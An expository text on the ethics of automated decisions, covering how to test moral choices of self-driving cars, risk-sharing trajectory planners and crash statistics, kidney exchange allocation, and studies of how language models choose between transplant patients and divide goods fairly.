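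Rewording a case can reveal whether a system's choices depend on irrelevant details. A tester could describe 100 crashes by how many people would die under each option, and then by how many would survive. Some systems vary their answers at random, so the tester should also repeat each description unchanged. If the system changes its answer in 6 crashes when the wording stays the same and in 30 when it changes, the new wording probably caused most of those 30 reversals.

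The two descriptions must give the same facts. The surveys on age suggested that "treat both groups equally" and "stay on course whoever is in the way" are different options, not two wordings of one. The participants who changed their minds about whom to shock were also responding to a new fact. Consistency doesn't make a system good, since one that always saved the smaller group would pass this test perfectly.

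Dilemmas can also show that a rule leads to results its authors reject. Suppose that a hospital's programmers write the rule "choose the option with the fewest deaths". They approve of the result in Foot's drug case, where following the rule saves five patients instead of one. But in Thomson's surgeon case, following it means killing the healthy visitor for his organs. Bjørgen and colleagues say that philosophers use the surgeon case in this way, as an objection to a form of utilitarianism that gives a more acceptable result in the trolley problem.

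The programmers might add "never kill a patient to obtain organs" and test the rule again. In Foot's case of the poisonous fumes, the new rule would still allow the hospital to make a gas that saves five patients and kills a sixth, since nobody takes organs. If the programmers reject that too, they have to revise the rule further or reconsider their verdict. Testing lets them discover, before the software treats anyone, that they cannot keep both the rule and the verdict, but it does not prove that their verdicts are right.

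The last use is to find an unstated priority. Bjørgen and colleagues describe the options in Millar's tunnel problem using eight features, each present or absent. Driving straight harms another person, while swerving harms the car's user and damages property. Both options override the user's autonomy. The remaining features, such as harm to animals and violations of privacy, are absent from both.

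If a car always drives straight on and kills a child rather than swerving and killing its passenger, it may be protecting the passenger, avoiding damage to property or just staying in its lane. To separate these explanations, a tester could place an empty parked car behind the child, so that both options damage property. The tester could then change the scene so that driving straight on kills the passenger and swerving kills the child. If the car saves its passenger in every version, it favours passengers over pedestrians in cases like these, even if its manufacturer has never announced such a policy.

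The pattern does not show how the priority arose. The car's programmers may have written a rule to protect passengers, or the car may have learned to do so from examples of human driving. To find out which, the tester would have to examine the software and its training data. A contributor to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* on moral dilemmas argues similarly that a person who rejects a sacrifice need not be following a philosophical theory that forbids it.

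## Sharing out risk among road users

In Millar's tunnel problem, driving on is certain to kill the child and swerving is certain to kill the passenger. A real car can only estimate what will happen, and it revises its estimates as it drives. Its speed and its distance from other people also affect who is in danger, long before any crash. Some engineers and philosophers therefore think designers should ask how much risk a car may impose on each person around it, instead of which person it should hit.

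### What a car knows before a crash

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes a car that estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. To decide whether to change lanes, the car can compare the 63% chance that someone will run out (90% × 70%) with the 2% chance that another vehicle is alongside. It also needs an estimate of how bad each collision would be, which depends partly on a moral judgment and not only on sensor data.

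In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) fill in the details of a typical crash dilemma to show how much is uncertain. A lorry veers towards a self-driving car with five passengers, and the car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The car lacks information on how heavy the lorry's load is, whether its driver will brake, how slippery the road is and whether the man will step aside. Many people would object to swerving if it were certain to kill him, but Nyholm and Smids suggest that many would accept it if the chance of killing him were 1%. Trolley cases don't help decide where between 1% and 100% swerving becomes wrong.

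Trolley cases also involve a single decision, whereas a car makes a long series of them. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) expects self-driving cars to plan with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making decisions in sequence without seeing the whole situation. The car gives a probability to each possible state of the world, picks an action, observes what happens and updates the probabilities before picking again. It looks for the actions that will bring the most reward over time, and engineers define the reward.

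Suppose a car's software estimates a 30% chance that a pedestrian will cross. She then turns her head towards the road, which pedestrians do three times as often when they are about to cross as when they are not. The new probability is 0.3 × 3 / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7), or about 56%. A car that had already slowed down at 30% would have more time to react, and any collision would be less severe.

Roff adds that a car could learn to handle trolley-like situations only by practising them hundreds or thousands of times, and somebody would first have to specify which outcomes count as right. Planning under uncertainty therefore still requires a moral judgment, which engineers make when they define the reward.

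### Who bears the risk in ordinary driving

In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) argues that ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view of the pavement, raise moral questions that people easily overlook. A car that slows down more protects pedestrians better but delays traffic. One driver's habits make little difference overall, but a manufacturer's setting applies to all its cars at every crossing, so even a small change could affect many people.

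Drivers' willingness to give way varies with the pedestrian's age and race, so manufacturers can't avoid deciding how to share out risk by having cars copy human drivers. American law could add another bias, because damages depend partly on the victim's lost income. A company could therefore limit its costs by making its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods.

Goodall discusses a Google patent in which a car driving between a large lorry and a small car moves slightly away from the lorry and towards the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, lorry drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and people in small cars slightly more, without having agreed to it. If people on low incomes own many of the smaller cars, a policy meant only to improve safety could leave them worse off.

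Another Google patent describes how a car could add up such risks. In its example, the car is waiting behind a lorry that blocks its view of the traffic lights, and could move left to see them. The car would multiply the magnitude of each bad event by its probability.

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
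| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses the view from its present camera position | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| A large lorry hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

The penalties add up to 8, so the car should move only if a better view is worth more than 8. The figures are illustrative, but giving a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian the same weight as a 1 in 10 chance of losing a useful camera view is a moral judgment. Goodall sees an advantage in writing such judgments down, because investigators can examine them after a crash and engineers can change them.

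Calculating risks also avoids a problem with strict rankings. A car that must avoid hitting other vehicles whenever possible might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping a collision, even if braking would make the collision much milder.

### How often a car has to choose

Himmelreich doubts that a working car could face a true trolley case, in which it cannot avoid a crash but can still control whom it harms. At low speed the car may have that control, but the harms will probably be unequal, because the pedestrian might die, whereas a passenger whose car hits a wall might only be injured. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car may not have time to steer. A broken car may not face a true trolley case either, because a fault that makes a crash unavoidable may also leave the car unable to steer.

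This objection is about what is technically possible, and Himmelreich concedes that it depends on engineering facts he can't settle. Like Bonnefon and colleagues, he rejects the simpler objection that such cases are too rare to matter, because rare events still happen eventually.

Crash records give a rough upper limit on how common such cases are. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. They had about 156 crashes with a reported injury, of which about three caused a serious injury or death. That is 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas.

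If a car had to choose which group to hit, the result would usually be a crash with injuries. So even if all 156 crashes had involved such a choice, it would have arisen only once every 1.4 million miles. The true rate must be much lower, since at least 73 of the crashes were rear-end collisions, which seldom involve a choice between victims. But the records can't show that no car faced such a choice, because they don't list each car's options.

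The same figures also support Himmelreich's point about rare events, because an event that has never happened in one fleet could happen every year in a country full of driverless cars. Americans drive trillions of miles a year. At Waymo's rate, a trillion miles would bring roughly 13,600 crashes with a serious injury or death. If one in a thousand of those crashes involved a forced choice, there would be about 14 forced choices. Waymo's rate is imprecise because it is based on only three crashes, and the one in a thousand is an assumption.

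Waymo's figures suggest that its cars haven't shifted danger from passengers to pedestrians and cyclists, a risk Hölzer sees in systems designed to minimise crashes. Waymo had 6 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 81, and 9 that injured cyclists, instead of about 56. The reduction in rear-end injury crashes was smaller, with 73 instead of 139. The page doesn't break down the victims by age or income, so it can't show whether there was the kind of unfairness that worries Goodall.

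Later figures support this. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes over more than 270 million miles by the end of June. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), it found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for the driverless cars, although the rate in Austin was higher.

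### A planner that shares out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned these ideas into software that anyone can download. A trajectory is a path together with the car's speed along it. The planner repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one would impose on every road user.
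2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk* falls to a lower level, and the car may use it only if nothing better is available.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest available level.
4. It follows the cheapest one for a single time step, then starts again.

For example, if overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum acceptable risk, the car stays behind, no matter how much time passing would save.

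A neural network predicts where each road user will go, giving a most likely path and a normal distribution around it. The planner combines this prediction with the shapes of the vehicles to calculate the probability of a collision. The calculation leaves out other kinds of uncertainty, such as sensor errors.

The harm depends mainly on how suddenly each party's velocity changes in the collision. For road user A, who collides with B, the change is:

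Δv(A) = [m(B) / (m(A) + m(B))] × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 v(A) v(B) cos α)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist crossing its path at 5 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 10.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6.

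A second formula converts this change into a harm *H* between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash records, using the probability of a serious injury as the measure of harm. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. They fitted one version for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The model leaves out property damage and personal features such as age and sex.

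The planner multiplies probability by harm at each moment and takes the highest result along the trajectory as the person's risk. It doesn't add up these values, because they describe the same possible collision.

### Four ways to count the risk

The planner then combines four terms. The first three resemble the total rule, the equality rule and the worst-off rule. *R*ᵢ is the risk to person *i*, and *n* is the number of people.

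- Total risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n
- Equality: J_E = the average difference in risk between two people, over all pairs
- Greatest possible harm: J_M = (the largest H)^γ, where γ is at least 1
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ

The cost of the risk is:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The weights *w* set the importance of each term. The planner scores valid trajectories on discomfort and lost time as well as risk, but uses only risk if no valid trajectory exists.

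The responsibility term gives less weight to a person's risk if they helped create it. Each *r* runs from 0 to just under 1. A pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher *r*, as does a driver who could have avoided the collision. People in motor vehicles always get a small *r*, because heavy, fast vehicles make the road more dangerous. Nyholm and Smids had criticised trolley cases for leaving out responsibility, which this term includes. However, the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

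The formula as printed also has a problem, because it divides the total risk by *n* but not the responsibility term. With four people, somebody with an *r* of 0.5 would have a weight of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the planner would count extra danger to that person as an improvement. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent this. Dividing the responsibility term by *n* as well would do so, because the weight would then be 0.125.

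### One car and two paths

In an example that leaves out responsibility, comfort and time, a car can take one of two paths. On path A, each of three people has a 0.04 chance of suffering a harm of 0.5. On path B, one of them has a 0.05 chance of suffering a harm of 0.9 and the other two are safe.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.045, 0, 0 |
| Total risk | 0.06 | 0.045 |
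| Total risk divided by three (J_B) | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Average difference (J_E) | 0 | 0.03 |
| Greatest possible harm (J_M, with γ = 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cost if every weight is 1 | 0.52 | 0.945 |

Total risk favours path B, while equality and greatest possible harm favour path A. With equal weights the planner takes path A, even though somebody is more than twice as likely to be hurt there. (If the three chances are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, compared with 5% on path B.)

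Equal weights don't give the terms equal influence. The planner takes path B only if:

0.005 w_B > 0.03 w_E + 0.4 w_M

If designers drop the term for greatest harm, total risk needs more than six times the weight of equality to change the choice. If they drop equality instead, total risk needs more than 80 times the weight of greatest harm. The second ratio is larger because the terms for total risk and equality contain small probabilities, while the term for greatest harm contains none.

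A planner that ignores probability can make strange choices. Suppose the chance of a collision on path B falls from 0.05 to 0.0001. Path B then has less than one six-hundredth of the total risk of path A, but its penalty under this term is still about 0.9, so the planner still takes path A. Geisslinger and colleagues included the exponent γ because they knew that this term neglects low probabilities. Setting γ to 50 would shrink the penalty to about 0.005 and send the car down path B. The exponent therefore determines how far a very unlikely injury can outweigh several more likely ones.

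The maximum acceptable risk can also determine which path the planner takes. If the maximum is 0.03, path B is no longer valid, because one person's risk there is 0.045. The planner then takes path A without comparing the costs.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and researchers had designed others to be dangerous. The team compared the planner, with equal weights, to a selfish planner that considered only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that ignored risk.

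Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner put its own car at slightly more risk than the selfish planner did, but greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. These vulnerable road users still faced more risk than people in cars, because a collision would hurt them more.

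These results show that the planner does what its designers intended, but they are based on the same risk estimates that the planner is built to reduce. The simulated accidents are a more independent check, and there the advantage for vulnerable people was much less clear, with similar harm to them under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The other road users in the simulation didn't react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test.

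### Whether the car should just brake

Some critics think a car in an emergency should not compare people's risks at all. Davnall (2020), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, uses vehicle physics to argue that an emergency stop is the best response to all such dilemmas on real roads. Hölzer also wants braking to be the default.

Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering moral and legal responsibility. He argues that even if it is right to divert the trolley from five people to one, a car should not swerve to avoid someone unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. Geisslinger's planner has no such rule, and could swerve towards one person if that lowered the combined cost enough.

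Braking by default would be simpler to program and easier to predict, but it only covers emergencies. A car driving between a lorry and a small car has no reason to brake, and its software still has to set its distance from each. Lawlor's condition would be hard to apply in this case if it ruled out even tiny risks, because moving away from one vehicle means moving closer to the other.

### What trolley cases can still contribute

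*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) notes that philosophers still disagree about whether the trolley problem is useful for programming cars. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends its usefulness while accepting much of the engineers' criticism. Keeling agrees that designers shouldn't give cars a list of answers to trolley cases, because a real car may not know how many people are at risk or how likely each is to survive. He thinks the cases can instead show which facts matter morally.

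Trolley cases can do this even if they never happen. Keeling compares them with the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts fairly well how real gases behave. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* similarly argues that a lack of realism isn't enough, and that critics have to identify a difference that stops people from applying the lessons of trolley cases to real accidents.

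One of Keeling's examples tests the claim that only the amount of harm matters. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can save the pedestrians by accelerating into the motorcyclist, which would kill him, or it can brake and let him hit and kill them. Minimising harm would require the car to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, which suggests that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters.

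Geisslinger's planner would probably brake too, but only because it estimates the risk of collisions with the car. It would not count the motorcyclist's collision with the crowd. The formula therefore treats harms that the car allows differently from harms that it causes, and Keeling's example reveals this choice.

The uncertainty objection is harder to answer. Keeling replies with the standard theory of decisions under risk, in which the car picks the action with the highest expected utility:

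expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here *p* is the probability of each possible situation and *u* is the moral value of the action's outcome in that situation. People judge the same kind of values in trolley cases, but without the probabilities. Designers have to decide what counts as utility before they can calculate expected utility.

This reply works for some of the planner's settings. Cases whose outcomes are certain can help people decide whether one grave injury is worse than three moderate ones, but not how much it matters that people face equal risks, as they would if the car tossed a coin. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include such facts, so his theory can give fairness a value. But people would have to judge cases that involve chance to work out that value and to set the maximum acceptable risk.

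### Who sets the weights

Planning by risk still trades one group off against another. If a fleet met the two-path situation 10,000 times, it would on average injure about 1,200 people moderately by always taking path A, or about 500 people severely by always taking path B. Injury would be uncertain in each encounter, but whoever set the weights would have chosen between these two results.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights open. They want all road users to agree on them and suggest surveys as the next step. Himmelreich also sees a political problem, because people with different values have to live with the same cars. Keeling accepts that a solution needs broad public support but, like LaCroix, denies that such support is enough.

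In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked a sample of people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other vehicles, using a slider with 99 steps. A crash was least likely in the middle position, and moving the car towards one vehicle raised the chance of hitting it. Any collision would kill everyone in both vehicles involved.

The 1,807 participants included in the analysis placed the car closer, on average, to the vehicle with fewer people in it. They put the car further from the fuller vehicle as the numbers became more unequal. They accepted a higher chance of a crash to make a crash with many deaths less likely. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than they gave a car carrying one person.

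The results were much the same when participants imagined riding in the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle made their own death more likely. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people had wanted to ride in cars that protected their passengers. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more willing to help others when doing so exposes them to a small risk instead of certain death. If so, the conflict between approving of a car and wanting to buy it may be milder in ordinary driving. However, the risk was imaginary, and more than half of the original 4,104 participants were excluded because they misunderstood the task.

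The slider measures how people weigh the number of possible victims against the chance of a crash. It provides little evidence about how much weight to give the greatest possible harm, because every collision was equally deadly. It also does not show over what period risks should be equal, and the period can change the best choice.

Suppose the same three people meet the two-path situation many times, and each is equally likely to be the one in danger on path B. Their average risk per encounter is then 0.015 on path B and 0.02 on path A, so path B is better for all of them. But if the cyclist is always the one in danger, path B more than doubles the cyclist's risk, from 0.02 to 0.045. The planner can't distinguish these two situations, because it compares risks at each time step without keeping a record of who bore them before.

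## Dividing a scarce good among groups

Unlike a car in traffic, a transplant service has a waiting list and faces the same shortage every day. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) chose kidneys as the test case for *Indecision Modeling* partly because the shortage is real. They noted that about 100,000 people in the United States needed an organ transplant, and about 22,000 had received one so far that year. Algorithms already help decide who gets which organ.

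Allocation problems have other advantages over crashes. Institutions already have rules for them, so a tester can compare a machine's choices with those rules as well as with a survey. A hospital also has time for options that a crash rules out, such as holding a lottery, dividing some goods into shares, or admitting that it is undecided and asking a committee.

### Breaking ties between transplant plans

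Many patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. Surgeons perform all the operations in a closed swap at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. This usually limits a swap to between two and four pairs. The number of possible combinations is too large for people to search, so several countries use software to find the best plan.

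Different kidney exchange plans can result in the same number of transplants. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients each have type B and a donor of type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others. Either way, two patients get kidneys and the third gets none.

Most kidney exchanges give weights to possible transplants, and a committee often sets them with little explanation. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to learn the weights from the public. They first asked 100 people to name characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Among those it ought to consider, people mentioned age 80 times, health-related behaviour 53 times and general health 44 times. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably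 raised its total.

Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Eight patients make 28 pairs, and everyone judged all of them. The researchers used the answers to give each type of patient a score, *p*, such that:

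P(people choose *i* over *j*) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had the highest score, which the researchers set at 1. An otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission came second at 0.236. The formula therefore predicts that people would choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time (1/1.236).

Noothigattu and colleagues warned that the ratio between two patients' scores does not show how many times as much people value one patient as the other. If people choose a young patient over an old one with a probability of 0.9, the young patient's score is nine times as high, but that does not make the young patient nine times as valuable to society. The probability reflects how reliably people make a choice, and people can agree almost unanimously about a tiny difference. McElfresh and colleagues found that people overwhelmingly chose a patient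 who had three drinks a week over one who had four. If 99% did so, one score would be 99 times the other, though hardly anyone would save one of the lighter drinkers instead of 98 of the heavier ones.

Freedman and colleagues took the same view of their scores. If the scores were used as an exchange rate between lives, they would favour saving one patient of the top type over four of the second type, whose scores add up to only 0.945. Nobody in the survey had compared groups of different sizes. The software therefore first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores to choose among the plans that achieve it.

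The size of the scores can still affect how a tie is broken. Suppose one plan saves one patient of the highest-scoring type and one of the lowest-scoring type, while another saves two patients of the second-highest type. The scores add up to 1.003 for the first plan and 0.473 for the second, so the first wins. Freedman and colleagues also tried weights that kept the same ranking but put equal steps of 0.001 between types. With those weights the totals are 1.993 and 1.998, so the second plan wins. These reversals seem to have mattered little in their simulations, because patients of each type were matched at almost the same rate under both sets of weights.

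Using the scores made a large difference to some patients, even though the scores only broke ties. Over five simulated years, the ordinary software matched about 62% of patients of every type. The version that used the scores matched about the same proportion overall, but matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. The change mostly affected pairs who were hard to match, such as those in which the patient had blood type O and could take a kidney only from a type O donor.

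### When people may toss a coin

Everyone in the Freedman survey had to pick a patient. To find out what is missed when people are forced to choose, McElfresh and colleagues asked two groups 15 questions about who should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin".

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
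|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (900 answers) | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could toss a coin (930 answers) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who were allowed to toss a coin chose to do so in about 30% of their answers. If they had been indifferent, they would have split evenly when forced to choose. Counting each toss as half a vote for each patient gives the more popular patient 77% of the vote, but the group that had to choose gave that patient 83%. Assuming that the two groups held similar views, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin tosses went to the more popular patient when tossing was not an option. So people who would rather not choose can still lean towards one patient, and forcing them to choose leaves their reluctance unrecorded.

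People toss a coin to decide which of two patients gets a kidney for different reasons. Suppose someone rates one pair of patients 9 and 8 for how much they deserve the kidney, and another pair 3 and 2. They would toss for both pairs if they toss when patients are similarly deserving, but only for the first pair if they toss when both patients are highly deserving. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several such explanations to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. Similar deservingness was the best fit for 27% of them, and high deservingness for 21%.

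*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends lotteries with the philosopher John Broome's idea that a person with a claim to a scarce good is owed a chance of getting it, even if somebody else receives it. On this view, as in Taurek's argument for equal chances, the lottery is a way of respecting the people who lose. The paper adds a practical reason, which is that if every institution always picks the same candidates, none learns how the rejected candidates would have fared. But McElfresh and colleagues suspect that people sometimes toss a coin just to avoid a hard decision or responsibility for it. Somebody with that motive might be equally happy for a doctor to decide, which matters for anyone who wants to turn people's answers into a policy.

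### How language models chose between patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave these surveys to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. These models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that the operation almost always succeeds and that a patient who doesn't get a kidney will probably die within a year. They presented the work at a conference in June 2026, according to Penn State's account of the study (Fetzer 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*).

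The first test had 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, daily drinks or number of dependants. Like most people, the models usually favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they disagreed about dependants. In two of the pairs, the patients differed only in whether they had one dependant or two. GPT-4o always chose the patient with two, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with one dependant 82% of the time in one pair and 92% in the other.

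Claude's answer may reflect the order of the patients rather than a preference for smaller families. In all three pairs that differed only in dependants, the patient with fewer came first, as "Patient A". When the researchers reversed the order, Claude changed its choice in five of the 14 pairs, so it may just have favoured Patient A when it had no strong view.

The second test repeated the 28 comparisons from the Freedman survey 30 times per model. The table shows how often each type of patient won.

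| Age | Drinking | Other health | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | Rare | Past cancer | 77% | 74% | 81% |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63% | 57% | 72% |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 72% | 47% |
| 30 | Frequent | Past cancer | 44% | 29% | 53% |
| 70 | Rare | Past cancer | 36% | 43% | 31% |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24% | 22% | 16% |
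| 70 | Frequent | Past cancer | 6% | 1% | 0% |

People, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ranked the same patients first and last but ordered those in between differently. People ranked the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank above the 30-year-old with a drinking habit and past cancer, so two disadvantages could outweigh youth. DeepSeek-R1 ranked every young patient above every old one. GPT-4o gave more weight to drinking than to age, but it put age first when it answered each question without seeing its earlier answers.

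A third test used harder trade-offs that had divided 150 people in earlier research. The models' choices closely matched people's when one patient was better placed in every respect, but the models often disagreed with the human majority when each patient had some advantage. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and to how many hours a patient could work afterwards, and less to how long a patient had waited.

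The models also answered much more uniformly than people did. In the 14-pair test, people chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs. This compares one model answering repeatedly with many different people, but Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison because a hospital might consult a single model again and again. Uniformity can be useful, since patients could reasonably complain if identical cases got different answers. But a doctor who sees the same confident recommendation every time may not learn that many people would disagree with it.

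Offering the models a coin toss barely changed this, because they seldom used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin toss with the option "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

Training four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people made the models better at predicting people's choices. The best of them, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, predicted 77% of forced choices, up from 58%, and 66% of choices that allowed a coin toss, up from 45%. The trained models did start tossing coins, but at the wrong times, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases in which a person had tossed one. The training examples described the patients but not the person deciding, so the models could not distinguish someone who often tossed a coin from someone who always chose.

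Individual views seem predictable. A small neural network trained on 20 of one person's forced choices correctly predicted 82% of that person's other choices on average. None of eight language models shown the same 20 choices got above about 64%.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that language models judge moral responsibility about as people do but do not act on those judgments when they allocate scarce medical resources, favoring a fair procedure instead. Longer reasoning strengthened this tendency. This finding seems to conflict with how heavily GPT-4o counted drinking in the kidney test. However, drinking can affect how well a transplant works as well as whether the patient is to blame, so a model could count it for reasons other than blame.

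### Envy and total benefit

Unlike a single kidney, a collection of goods can be divided among people in many ways. A division is *envy-free* if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example in which envy-freeness conflicts with maximizing total benefit. In a version with named items, Dana values a bicycle at 45, a guitar at 20 and a radio at 35, while Eli values them at 35, 40 and 25.

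| Dana gets | Eli gets | Value to Dana | Value to Eli | Total | Who is envious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Guitar | 45 | 40 | 85 | Nobody |
| Bicycle, radio | Guitar | 80 | 40 | 120 | Eli |
| Bicycle | Guitar, radio | 45 | 65 | 110 | Dana |
| Radio | Bicycle | 35 | 35 | 70 | Dana |

The greatest possible total is 120, but that division makes Eli envy Dana, because he values her two items at 60 and his guitar at only 40. Every way of handing out all three items causes envy. The best envy-free division leaves the radio unused and lowers the total benefit by 35 units. An equal division can still cause envy. In the last row, each person has goods they value at 35, but Dana would rather have the bicycle.

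Money can remove the conflict. If Dana takes the bicycle and radio and pays Eli 20, each ends up with 60 and neither wants to swap. Any payment between 10 and 30 would prevent envy while keeping the total at 120, if money is worth the same to both.

Hosseini and Khanna asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to propose the fairest division in ten problems that people had answered for a 2007 study. Each model answered every problem 100 times. In one problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money. Suppose each person receives one good, and they value their own goods at 45, 40 and 45. If the second person gets the money, everyone has a total value of 45, but the third person envies the first because the third values the first's good at 50. If the third person gets the money instead, nobody envies anyone, and the totals are 45, 40 and 50.

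Of the people who answered, 55.1% proposed the equal division and 12.7% the envy-free one. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8% of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 in none. In another problem, where perfect equality had no other advantage, 32.6% of people chose it, while GPT-4o chose it in one of its 100 answers and the other models never did.

The results were different when the researchers had the models choose from a short menu of divisions. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in all five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of the five. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it. GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have favoured equality but failed to find an equal division when they had to work one out themselves. The models' explanations support this, because they often described giving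 out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most and contained errors in comparing values. Testers who ask only for proposals could mistake poor calculation for indifference to equality.

### Judging one's own share

The models in that study divided goods among other people, while those in *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) received a share themselves. Each model took the part of one of four pirates sharing ten items, and answered the same 1,500 questions that 150 people had answered. In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73. This share is *proportional* because $73 is more than $59, a quarter of the total. It may not be envy-free, because another pirate could have items that this pirate values at $90.

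Some questions asked whether the share was acceptable, and others asked whether the pirate would like to swap with someone. The models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of the seven models in the main comparison, did so 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. The models agreed with people most when a share was very large or very small, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

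The models were generally stricter than people. Han and colleagues compared answers about whether a share was acceptable with answers about whether to swap it. People called their share acceptable 73% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra only 30%. But when asked whether to swap, people kept their share 31% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 26%. People can accept a share even when they would prefer another, whereas the model seems to have rejected its share because another was better.

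This strictness could hurt someone who lets a model negotiate for them. When goods can't be split, there may be no envy-free way to divide all of them, as Dana and Eli's case shows. A model that insisted on an envy-free division might reject an offer its user would have been happy with.

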